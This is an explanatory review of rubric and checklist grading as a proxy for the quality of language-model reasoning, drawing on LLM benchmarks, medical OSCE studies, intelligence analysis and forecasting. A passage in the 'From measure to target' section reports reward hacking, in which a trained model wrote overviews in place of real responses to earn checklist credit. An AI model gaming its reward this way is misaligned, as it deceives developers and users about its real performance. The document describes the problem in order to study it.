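# Rubric compliance as a misleading proxy when grading model reasoning

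## What is rubric grading of model reasoning, and what is the grade meant to measure?

Rubric grading means scoring a piece of work against a written list of criteria rather than by overall impression. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the practice, traces the idea to educational measurement and follows its spread to large language models. Developers now use rubrics both to test these models and to train them. In both uses, the rubric score, a single number that sums up which criteria an answer met, stands in for the answer's quality, which is harder to observe.

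An answer can score well on a rubric and still reach the wrong conclusion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints a rubric for a question about a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis, meaning that his blood is far too acidic. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total need of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting all of it quickly is dangerous, so the reference answer, which graders treat as correct, recommends about 150 mEq. The rubric offers 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 mEq, 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, 3 for showing the arithmetic, 3 for using the patient's data and 2 for interpreting his blood values. An answer that meets every other criterion but recommends 600 mEq would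 score 17 of 22 points, or 77%, even though a doctor who followed it would give four times the recommended dose.

### From prompt to score

Grading starts from a prompt, the question or instruction that the model receives. A person or another model then writes criteria for a good answer. Chen and colleagues want each criterion to be independent of the others and to give the same verdict no matter who applies it. *Rubricon* (2026) gives this example of a badly written criterion: "Includes the Greek alphabet and states that it has 24 letters." An answer that prints the alphabet but omits the count fails even though it is half right, so the advice is to split the criterion in two. A latitude and a longitude may share one criterion, because neither is much use alone. Even the fairly mechanical step of splitting criteria therefore requires a judgment about what the reader needs.

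A rubric can contain presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something, such as a fact or a warning, and absence criteria, which it meets by avoiding something, such as a false claim. Each criterion usually carries a weight. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model label every criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common error to avoid), and for one of their training methods they turned these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The exact weights may matter less than one would guess, since in a later experiment a model trained without the labels scored 38.8% on a medical benchmark, against 37.2% for one trained with them.

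A judge, either a person or a model, then decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Large projects nearly always use a model because they need so many verdicts. One pass through the 20,000 medical prompts of *Rubrics as Rewards*, with 16 answers per prompt and 7.5 criteria per rubric, would take about 2.4 million separate verdicts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reproduces typical instructions for a model judge, which must explain each verdict and fail any criterion the answer doesn't fully meet.

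Most schemes allow only two verdicts, 1 for met and 0 for not met. The score is then the sum of weight times verdict, divided by the total weight:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Another rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* is for a question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. Three of its criteria are that the answer chooses ethanol (weight 5), explains the choice by the polarity of the two solvents (weight 5) and, optionally, adds further detail (weight 2). On these criteria, an answer that chooses ethanol and explains why, without the extra detail, scores (5 + 5 + 0) / 12, or 83%. An answer that explains polarity well, adds detail and then chooses benzene scores (0 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 58%.

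Criteria with negative weights need a small change to the formula. Mahmoud and colleagues add the absolute value of a negative weight to an answer's points if the answer avoids the fault, and they divide the total by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The bicarbonate rubric has one such criterion, with a weight of −1, for recommending the full calculated amount without mentioning the risks of rapid correction. The answer with the wrong dose avoids this fault, so its score rises slightly, to 18 out of 23.

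Yes-or-no verdicts also hide the difference between an omission and an error, which matters to doctors. An answer that omits the dose and one that states a dangerous dose both get zero on the dosing criterion. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) uses a finer scale on several of its dimensions, with 1 for met, 0.5 for partly met, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. One response in that paper met one of seven equally weighted criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored 35.71 points out of 100.

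Aggregation, the rule that turns verdicts into a score, can be a fixed weighted sum or left to the judge. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and having it give one mark from 1 to 10. That version gave their best results overall, and they describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. A possible reason for the brittleness, as in the 600 mEq answer, is that points for lesser criteria can offset a failure on the main one.

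### Right answers, sound steps and overall impressions

Outcome grading checks only whether the final answer is correct, while process grading checks the steps that led to it. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why the steps matter. Crossing out both 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is the right answer. An outcome grader would award full marks even though the method is invalid.

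The researchers found six recurring kinds of correct answer with unsound reasoning in the output of a small model trained on outcomes alone. In the oddest, which they call a miracle step, a derivation makes no progress and then the right result appears. To investigate where these results came from, they made the model answer without written reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of flawed solution. They conclude that memory of the answer from earlier training is a likely contributor. Larger models also reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. On 32 problems chosen because the small model had only ever solved them unsoundly, the reasoning was faulty in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct solutions and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because these are 2025 models tested on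 hand-picked problems, the figures show that the fault exists in strong models but are weak evidence of how common it is.

To address this, Mang and colleagues wrote a rubric for the reasoning on each problem and trained the model against it, which cut miracle steps by 71%. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. This is good evidence that grading reasoning against criteria can work better than grading only the final answer, but it comes from mathematics, where a competent reader can usually tell whether a step is valid.

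Many rubrics include both outcome and process items without marking which is which. In the bicarbonate rubric, the dose is an outcome, while the formula and the arithmetic are process. Process grading applies to the reasoning as written. If a model can produce the answer without any reasoning, as the 64-answer test suggests, a tidy derivation is weak evidence of how the model reached the answer.

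The alternative to both is rubric-free judgment, in which the judge sees the prompt and the answer but no criteria, and gives an overall verdict, such as a mark from 1 to 10 or a choice between two answers. This is vaguer than a rubric and harder to audit, and judges have their own biases. But a judge without a rubric can object to a fault that nobody thought to include in one, so Mahmoud and colleagues use rubric-free judgment to check rubric scores.

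### What a good grade could mean

People who cite a rubric score usually want it to measure accuracy, usefulness or calibration. An answer is accurate if it is true, and useful if it helps the person who receives it to do or decide something. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted things happen, so about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence should turn out to be right. An improvement in one of these properties does not guarantee an improvement in the others.

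Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured accuracy and usefulness separately. Three language models, given ten medical scenarios on their own, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to work through the scenarios, some with one of those models and some by whatever means they would normally use at home. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the odds of success were 1.76 times higher in the group without one. Transcripts explain part of the gap. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and even when a model suggested the right condition, users often failed to include it in their final answer. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are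 old, and newer ones may well ask better questions, but the study still shows that usefulness can't be inferred from accuracy alone.

Models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in calibration. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of one model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The first copy was rewarded only for correct answers, while the second also lost reward when its stated confidence did not match the result. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 63.0% and 62.1%, so grading the answers alone would not have distinguished them. But the average gap between confidence and actual success was 0.37 for the first copy and 0.03 for the second. At 63% accuracy, a gap of 0.37 means that the first copy's stated confidence was, in effect, close to 100% on every question.

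A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming Pope. One of them does, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help predict which cardinal will be chosen. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) shows more generally that the same is true of any predictor that ignores the evidence and always states the base rate.

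Of these three properties, the bicarbonate rubric covers accuracy (the dose and the formula) and part of usefulness (the explanation), but not calibration. A model that stated the dose as certain would get the same score as one that gave it 60% confidence, regardless of which level of confidence was better justified.

### How rubrics became standard

Some tasks don't need a rubric because a program can check the answer, by comparing a sum with the known result or running code against tests. Training on such automatic checks has worked very well in mathematics and programming, but medical advice, legal analysis and most everyday requests can't be checked this way. For these, developers had relied on reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, or on a judge's overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues object that reward models tend to rely on superficial features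 such as length and formatting. Rubrics were meant to be a middle ground between automatic checks and these methods, because they break "is this a good answer?" into smaller questions that a judge is more likely to get right.

HealthBench, from OpenAI, is one of three pieces of work from 2025 that set the pattern for current practice. It is a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. *Medmarks* (2026), a later collection of medical benchmarks, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 distinct criteria, and that a language model generated most of the conversations from situations the physicians had listed. Each criterion has a positive or negative point value, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and instruction following, so the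 overall score combines several kinds of quality. Subtracting points can also make it impossible to tell methods apart by score. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports that on the hardest conversations nearly every method tried on small open models scored zero overall, the lowest score the benchmark allows.

HealthBench was built to measure models, but *Rubrics as Rewards* used rubrics to train them. To get enough rubrics, its researchers had language models write them from reference answers, about 20,000 in medicine and 20,000 in science. Rubrics written this way can contain errors. The boric acid question asks about "immulcifiers", presumably a garbling of "emulsifiers", and the model-written rubric gives four points for explaining them. The best version of the method still beat training on a judge's 1-to-10 score given without a rubric, by up to 31%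 in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but arguably stronger evidence, because that benchmark's answers are right or wrong, while HealthBench is itself graded by rubric.

One of their comparisons helps to locate where the benefit comes from. All four figures are scores on the same 1,000 HealthBench prompts.

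| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Either a reference answer or a rubric alone accounts for most of the improvement, and using both adds about four points. Rubrics written by physicians did no better than the best synthetic ones, at 34.8%.

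Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) extended the idea from expert questions to ordinary requests in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each one, they had models produce answers of varying quality and another model list the ways those answers could fail. That list became a checklist of yes-or-no questions, weighted by importance. A judge graded each item from 0 to 100, with help from a small program for items that code could check, such as the number of commas. Training on the results improved the model on all five benchmarks, including a rise of 6 points on InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions. None of the other training signals they tried improved it on all five.

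### From measure to target

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the model writes 16 answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over thousands of prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues use a simpler method, in which the model learns to prefer the higher-scoring of two answers to each prompt. In both methods, the score is the only feedback the algorithm receives, so nothing else in the process will correct a wrong score.

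The rubric score is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. A model is reward hacking when it raises the proxy while moving away from what the proxy was meant to measure. The model need not intend this, because the training algorithm strengthens whatever scored well. Economists call the broader problem Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

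A score has to meet a lower standard to work as a measure than as a training target. A judge might give credit for a vague remark about side effects when the criterion calls for a specific one. If two models make such remarks equally often, the error raises both scores and the comparison between them still holds. But if the judge is used to train a model, those of the model's 16 answers that contain the vague remark score higher, so the remark becomes more common with each round. An error that affected one answer in fifty could end up in most of them. A training target therefore has to be right about answers that no one has written yet, as well as the ones being graded. For the same reason, Viswanathan and colleagues worry more about undeserved credit than about credit wrongly withheld, and they wanted objective, narrow criteria.

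Their results also show that a scoring method can rank answers well and still provide a poor training signal. On RewardBench, which tests how well a scoring method picks the better of two answers, the reward model Skywork got 98.1% on reasoning and the checklists got 88.5%. Yet training on Skywork's scores reduced how often the model satisfied every constraint in an instruction, from 71.4% to 69.5%, while training on the checklists raised it to 75.3%. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, training on Skywork's scores gave much better results than training on the checklists.

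The checklists could also be hacked. In early experiments, the model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself, and still received credit under the checklists. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added a requirement to every checklist, at the maximum weight of 100, that the response address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a suitable tone.

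## Do checklists measure expertise in people?

Medical schools graded people against checklists long before anyone graded language models that way. They usually do this in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move through a series of stations. At each station, candidates interview a simulated patient or carry out a procedure while an examiner ticks off what they do. The examiner often also gives a global rating of the overall quality of the performance, which is the closest human equivalent of judgment without a rubric. Because both marks describe the same performance, researchers can test which of them rises with experience.

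*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students working with patients), 14 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 14 practising family physicians. Each conducted two 15-minute patient interviews. The family physicians received the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores.

Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, give the usual explanation that checklists reward thoroughness, while experts are accurate without being thorough. A student who doesn't yet know what matters asks about everything. An experienced doctor with a likely diagnosis in mind skips the questions whose answers wouldn't change it, and loses a point for each one on the list, just as if they had skipped it out of ignorance.

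The 1999 result fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. A global rating is an examiner's opinion, and an experienced doctor's confident manner may raise it. The experiment was also small, and both its stations were in psychiatry.

### Evidence that checklists do track training

Many medical educators nevertheless came to treat the finding as a general rule. Wood and Pugh (2019) tested it on 27 stations from three sittings of an examination for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. At 13 stations, checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training. Only one station reproduced the earlier pattern, in which ratings rose with training but checklist scores didn't.

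All of these candidates were in training, so checklists might still fail to distinguish experts from trainees. They did distinguish them in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart ultrasound, where the median checklist score was 110 for interns, 264 for residents and 307 for consultants. Checklist scores also correlated closely with global ratings (0.88). Checklists may have worked here because an expert can skip fewer steps in an ultrasound scan than in an interview.

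*Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) cites a systematic review of 45 simulation studies, many of them on surgery, which concluded that the case for checklists was stronger than earlier work had suggested. In the 16 studies that allowed the comparison, checklist scores and global ratings had an average correlation of 0.76. Raters agreed with one another about as well on checklists (0.81) as on global ratings (0.78).

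An average like that can include some very poor checklists. Dankbaar and colleagues studied 144 Dutch residents at the end of a two-week emergency course, using a checklist of about ten critical decisions. Its scores correlated at only 0.19 with the global rating and had no reliable relation to a knowledge test. They seem to have depended heavily on which case a resident was given. Residents given a patient in shock from blood loss made 40% of the listed decisions correctly and in time, while those given any other case made more than 90%. Yet the global ratings hardly differed between cases. The raters, who came from several specialties, also disagreed about which items were relevant. No score from this examination is very reliable, because each resident faced only one case, but the checklist was the least reliable of the clinical measures.

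These studies show that a checklist can miss expertise, but they don't support a general rule that checklists do. Whether a checklist misses it probably depends on the quality of the list and the type of task.

### One serious error, one lost point

A checklist can also give high scores to people who aren't competent to do a procedure alone. Ma, Zalunardo and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing the use of global rating scale with checklists*, filmed 34 first-year residents inserting a central venous catheter (a tube that runs into a large vein) on a simulator. Two trained evaluators scored each film on a 10-item checklist, a 21-item checklist and a global rating scale. On the last item of the global scale, they judged 13 residents not competent to do the procedure alone, but 11 of those 13 had scored at least 80% on the checklists.

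All eleven had made serious errors. Five broke sterile technique, four let go of the guidewire that steers the catheter (typically for about half a minute), and two made more than six attempts. In real patients, such errors can lead to infection or a wire lost in the bloodstream. The longer checklist included sterile technique and control of the wire, but each was only one of 21 items, so a resident who failed both and did everything else would have scored 90%. Scores on neither checklist were clearly related to the safety part of the global rating.

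Low scores were more informative than high ones. Every resident who scored below 80% was also incompetent by the global rating, so the checklists could identify residents who weren't ready but couldn't confirm competence.

The two evaluators agreed only moderately on who was competent, so the standard of comparison may itself have been a matter of opinion. *Diagnosing Technical Competence in Six Bedside Procedures* (Walzak, Bacchus and colleagues, 2015) largely avoids this problem, because its raters agreed almost perfectly on competence across 218 filmed procedures. The checklists ranked those performances well. A randomly chosen competent performance would have a higher checklist score than a randomly chosen incompetent one 84% to 93% of the time, depending on the procedure. Yet the pass marks, which the researchers set by standard methods, still let through too many incompetent performances,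 so a score that ranks people well can still be a poor basis for certifying them.

One possible remedy is to identify the items that matter most. *Consensus-Based Expert Development of Critical Items for Direct Observation* does this for bedside ultrasound, because success on many trivial items can mask a single serious error. Another is to give important items more weight. Homer and colleagues rescored a final-year medical examination, replacing its weighted items and partial credit with a simpler scheme. The pass rate barely changed, from 88.9% to 89.7%, but eight candidates (3%) got a different result. The researchers estimate that these were about 30% of the candidates near the pass mark. Gunjal and colleagues found that weights made little difference to a trained model's benchmark score, but they compared averages, which can't reveal changes of this kind in individual results.

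### Shorter lists that separate diagnoses

If experts lose points on questions that don't affect the diagnosis, examiners could remove those questions. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, tested this with 155 fourth-year medical students in Chicago. Staff at four medical schools had written six patient cases with checklists of about 20 items each. Four clinicians picked the items that helped distinguish between the competing diagnoses in each case, and the researchers compared students' scores on the full lists with their scores on these items alone.

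| Measure | Full list | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the simulated patients who filled in the list (kappa, where 1 is perfect) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| How well an average item separated strong from weak students | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Generalizability (how far scores would hold up on other cases) | 0.504 | 0.533 |

Dropping items usually makes a test less consistent, so the rise in consistency suggests that the extra items mostly added noise. Yudkowsky and colleagues conclude that students can perform thoroughness items without thinking, so those items are weak measures of clinical reasoning. The two lists did not differ significantly in difficulty or rated relevance, so the clinicians had not simply kept the harder or more relevant items.

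The gain in generalizability was small, though, and most of these figures concern the consistency of the scores, which can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. The study makes a good case for cutting items that aren't relevant to the decision, but it would be stronger if it had also shown that students who scored high on the short lists later diagnosed real patients better.

### Checklists as aids

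The success of checklists in hospitals may make them look more suitable for grading than they are. Surgeons and nurses use them to avoid forgetting steps, and AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, credits them with preventing hospital-acquired infections and surgical errors. A checklist used this way doesn't need to distinguish good practitioners from bad ones. "Wash your hands with soap", the first step in a well-known infection checklist, is valuable even if everyone who uses the list complies, but it would then be useless for ranking them.

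In *The Application of a Performance-Based Self-Administered Intra-procedural Checklist on Surgical Trainees*, six trainees each removed two gallbladders without a checklist and then two with one. The median number of errors per unit of time fell from 3.84 to 1.51. Easier operations can't explain the improvement, since four of the 12 operations with the checklist were anatomically difficult, compared with one of the 12 without it. But every trainee did the checklist operations after the others, so practice may have helped.

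Checklists have a weaker record in diagnosis. AHRQ explains why by distinguishing errors of execution from errors of planning. In an error of execution, the clinician has the right plan but forgets a step or marks the wrong limb, and a list of specific tasks can catch that. In an error of planning, the plan itself is wrong, perhaps because the clinician lacks some knowledge. For these errors, diagnostic checklists often include a prompt such as "What else can it be?", which reminds clinicians to review their own thinking but doesn't suggest what they missed.

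More specific checklists can help. In AHRQ's summary of the trials, medical students detected 50.1% of the abnormalities on chest X-rays with a checklist for reading them and 41.9% without it. SLOW, a more general tool for slowing down and guarding against particular biases, made no significant difference for clinicians. Overall, AHRQ found mixed evidence, with gains mainly among junior clinicians and in difficult cases, and judged that checklists for diagnostic reasoning were not ready for clinical use.

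### Following a method in intelligence analysis

After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, a 2004 US law required intelligence analysts to use structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for weighing evidence. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates every combination from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst then removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses, adds up only the negative ratings for each one, and favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

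Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out an odd consequence of that rule in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. Suppose five pieces of evidence are rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for one hypothesis, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for another. ACH prefers the second hypothesis because it ignores all the support for the first.

They tested the method on 50 British analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half were trained in ACH and then used it, while the other half worked however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, so the researchers could calculate the right answer with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. The most likely tribe was Conda, at 46%.

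In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) reviewed the same analysts' written work to see what each had done.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the evidence separated the hypotheses | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was to key evidence | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
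| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

A judge with a rubric based on the first three rows would have graded the ACH group far higher, although it chose the right tribe about as often as the other group. The fourth row suggests that this was partly because ACH has no step for base rates, which were decisive in this task. On the 12 characteristics alone, the man fits the Acanda tribe slightly better than Conda, but Acanda makes up only 5% of the population and Conda 30%. An analyst who weighed every characteristic perfectly but ignored the population shares would have picked a tribe with an 8% chance of being right.

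The analysts' probabilities were no better. On average they were 0.26 away from the correct values with ACH and 0.21 away without it, compared with 0.33 for random numbers. The difference between the groups could easily be chance, so although ACH didn't improve the probabilities, there is little evidence that it made them worse. ACH did improve the analysts' ratings of how useful each characteristic was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with real usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But analysts who rated usefulness better were not noticeably more accurate in their final judgments.

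Simple arithmetic helped much more. The probabilities each analyst gave for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to total 100%, the average error fell by 35%. When they also averaged all 50 analysts' answers, it fell by 61%.

The experiment used one artificial task and a modest number of fairly new analysts, whose ACH training lasted half a day. Mandel and colleagues also concede that the judgments carried little information about which tribe was likelier, so any difference between the groups was harder to detect. The experiment shows that analysts can follow more of the recommended steps and get no closer to the answer, though it can't show that ACH never works.

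### Answering for the process or for the result

People can also be held accountable for following a checklist. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared this with accountability for results in a ten-month forecasting tournament. They gave 1,850 people the same training in good forecasting practice, such as looking up how often similar events have happened, and asked 137 questions about world politics. They then randomly assigned them to three groups. The first was accountable only for the accuracy of its forecasts, the second only for the quality of its process, and the third for both equally.

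The process score had a stronger basis than most rubrics. Half of it came from behaviour that had predicted accuracy in the previous three years of the tournament, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many sources they linked to. The other half came from trained forecasters' ratings of the written justifications.

Even so, the outcome group, which was held accountable for accuracy, was more accurate. When each group's forecasts were averaged, the outcome group had a Brier score of 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster would score roughly the same as the outcome group by always giving 63% to what later happened, and roughly the same as the process group by always giving 59%. The gap was smaller between individual forecasters, and it disappeared on a second measure of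 accuracy. Individuals in the outcome and process groups did about equally well on early questions, but those in the outcome group did better on later ones.

In every group in the tournament, people who reported using more of the guidelines made better forecasts. Rewarding good practice still worked less well than rewarding accuracy, as one would expect if the process score was an imperfect proxy. Gaming is not the only possible explanation, however. Forecasters didn't know exactly which behaviours counted, and the outcome group received accuracy scores throughout the season, while the process group saw only how each question had turned out. More frequent feedback on accuracy may explain part of the difference.

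Chang and colleagues also included a group with no accountability. Its Brier score was much worse, at 0.411 against 0.282 for a comparable group accountable for outcomes. This comparison is weaker because they recruited the forecasters with no accountability separately and gave them no training, so it remains unclear how much process accountability improves on none.

Process accountability's one clear advantage was in sharing knowledge. When other forecasters read a justification from the process group, they changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. The changes improved accuracy by about the same amount whichever group had written the justification. The hybrid group kept most of both benefits. Its justifications changed readers' forecasts 9.9% of the time, and the researchers couldn't distinguish its individual accuracy from the outcome group's.

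## When does a rubric score track correct answers?

In mathematics, rubric scores can be checked directly against an answer key. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scores with correctness on 100 solutions that a language model had written at different stages of its training. A model judge applied 664 criteria to them. Some criteria described steps that a good solution should contain, some described likely mistakes, and some gave credit for optional extras such as an especially efficient method.

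| | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended steps taken | 74.2% | 24.7% | 0.62 |
| Listed mistakes made | 2.5% | 24.2% | −0.31 |
| Optional extras included | 12.5% | 0% | 0.28 |

All three correlations are in the expected direction and unlikely to be due to chance, but they differ a lot in strength. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. That share is about 38% for the recommended steps, 10% for the mistakes and 8% for the extras, so the recommended steps are a fairly good clue to whether the answer is right, and the other two are weak ones. The list of mistakes is probably a weak clue because it covers only the errors its writer expected. Incorrect solutions contained just a quarter of the listed mistakes, so most of these solutions must have gone wrong in some other way.

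Correct solutions also missed about a quarter of the recommended steps. Some may have taken a different valid route or left out steps that seemed obvious, much as experienced doctors skip questions on an OSCE checklist. The judge probably misgraded others, since two of the researchers agreed with it on only 89.3% of the criteria.

Part of the correlation comes from the way Xie and colleagues made the rubrics. They gave GPT-5 the correct answer to each problem, along with several solutions labelled right or wrong, and asked it to write criteria. In one problem, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the task is to find xy + 1/(xy). Multiplying the two equations gives xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, so the answer is 10. One recommended step in the rubric is to isolate the expression and state that it equals 10, so a solution with the wrong answer can't meet that criterion, however good its reasoning.

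### What the reference answer contributes

Rubric scores might therefore track correctness mainly because the judge has the answer. Lin (2026) tested this in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* with 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, in subjects from physics to Chinese composition. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered every question at three levels of reasoning effort. Each of these six configurations then graded all the answers three times, along with a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers, for a total of 3,456 grades.

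Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

reliability = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between judges + remaining variance)

A value of 1 means that every judge would give an answer the same score, while a value near 0 means that the score depends on who graded it or on chance. The six judges reached 0.922. Six configurations of two stronger and more expensive models gave almost the same scores, so using a better judge made little difference.

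For 12 of the questions, Lin then took away parts of the guidance and had the six judges grade the same answers again.

| What the judge had | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to reliability. Removing the official answer as well made the judges less consistent and raised their scores by 7.4% of full marks. Judges set to think harder then stayed closer to the original scores than those set to think less, although this setting had hardly mattered when the judges had the official answer.

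The results for individual questions suggest why. Without guidance, the judges still separated good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could solve themselves. On questions where they could only check an answer against the key, the spread of scores fell by about two thirds. A judge without the key has to solve the problem before it can grade the solution, so it needs the same ability as the model it is grading.

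Lin's title is somewhat misleading, because it counts the official answer as part of the rubric. If "rubric" means only a list of criteria, the experiment suggests that grading these questions requires an answer key, not a rubric. The evidence for that is thin, though, because only five of the 12 questions had answers that differed enough to show how well the judges could tell them apart, and three of the 12 were writing tasks with no official answer.

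Lin also didn't test criteria without the official answer, so the experiment can't show that they are useless on their own. Gunjal and colleagues tested this in training and found that a rubric written without a reference answer helped about as much as a reference answer alone. Their prompts were medical questions, many of which have no single correct answer. Criteria probably matter more for such questions than for an exam with an official answer key.

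### Consistent grades and correct grades

Highly reliable grades can still be wrong, because judges who share a mistaken standard will agree with one another and produce a high reliability coefficient. Testing validity, or whether the scores measure what they are supposed to measure, requires an outside standard, such as the marks of expert examiners.

Lin had no human marks for comparison but offers some indirect evidence of validity. The blank sheet scored zero every time, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks because the judges were mostly comparing the official answer with itself. A better sign is that GPT-5.6 Luna's average score rose from 79.0% to 93.4% with more effort, although Claude Sonnet 5's scores didn't rise. The essay results are more worrying because the six configurations' scores differed by no more than 4%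 of full marks, whatever guidance the judges had. As Lin acknowledges, either the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell good prose from bad, and only human readers could settle which is true.

A judge model can also grade consistently and still be wrong. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B grade students' short science answers ten times each, with a reference answer provided. Their strictest setting kept only the answers on which all ten grades agreed, 85.6% of the total. Even among these, the model's verdict on whether the answer was correct differed from the human label in 19% of cases. Some of those labels may be mistaken, but treating the model's consistency as a sign of accuracy would be risky.

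The coefficient can also be misleadingly low. On six of Lin's questions, for which the examiners had published no scoring criteria, reliability was only 0.466, yet the judges' scores for a given answer were no further apart than on most of the other questions. The coefficient was low because all the answers received similar scores, so the differences between judges were large relative to the differences between answers. For the same reason, a set that mixes excellent answers with terrible ones can produce a high coefficient.

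### Criteria without an answer key

Most everyday requests have no official answer, so grading has to rely on the criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests judges in this situation with 1,147 pairs of responses. In each pair, the judge has to pick the response that people preferred. "Correct" here means preferred by people, a looser standard than a right answer in mathematics.

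Zhang and colleagues report that judges without a rubric typically scored 40% to 47%, while the best methods that had the judge write its own rubric reached about 58%. Random guessing would score 50%. The judges without a rubric did worse than chance because the researchers had picked pairs likely to mislead them, including many where the worse response was longer or better formatted.

Those two figures come partly from different models, so the comparison exaggerates what a rubric adds. In a fairer test, Zhang and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only the source of the rubric.

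| Judge | No rubric | Rubric written by the judge | Rubric written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
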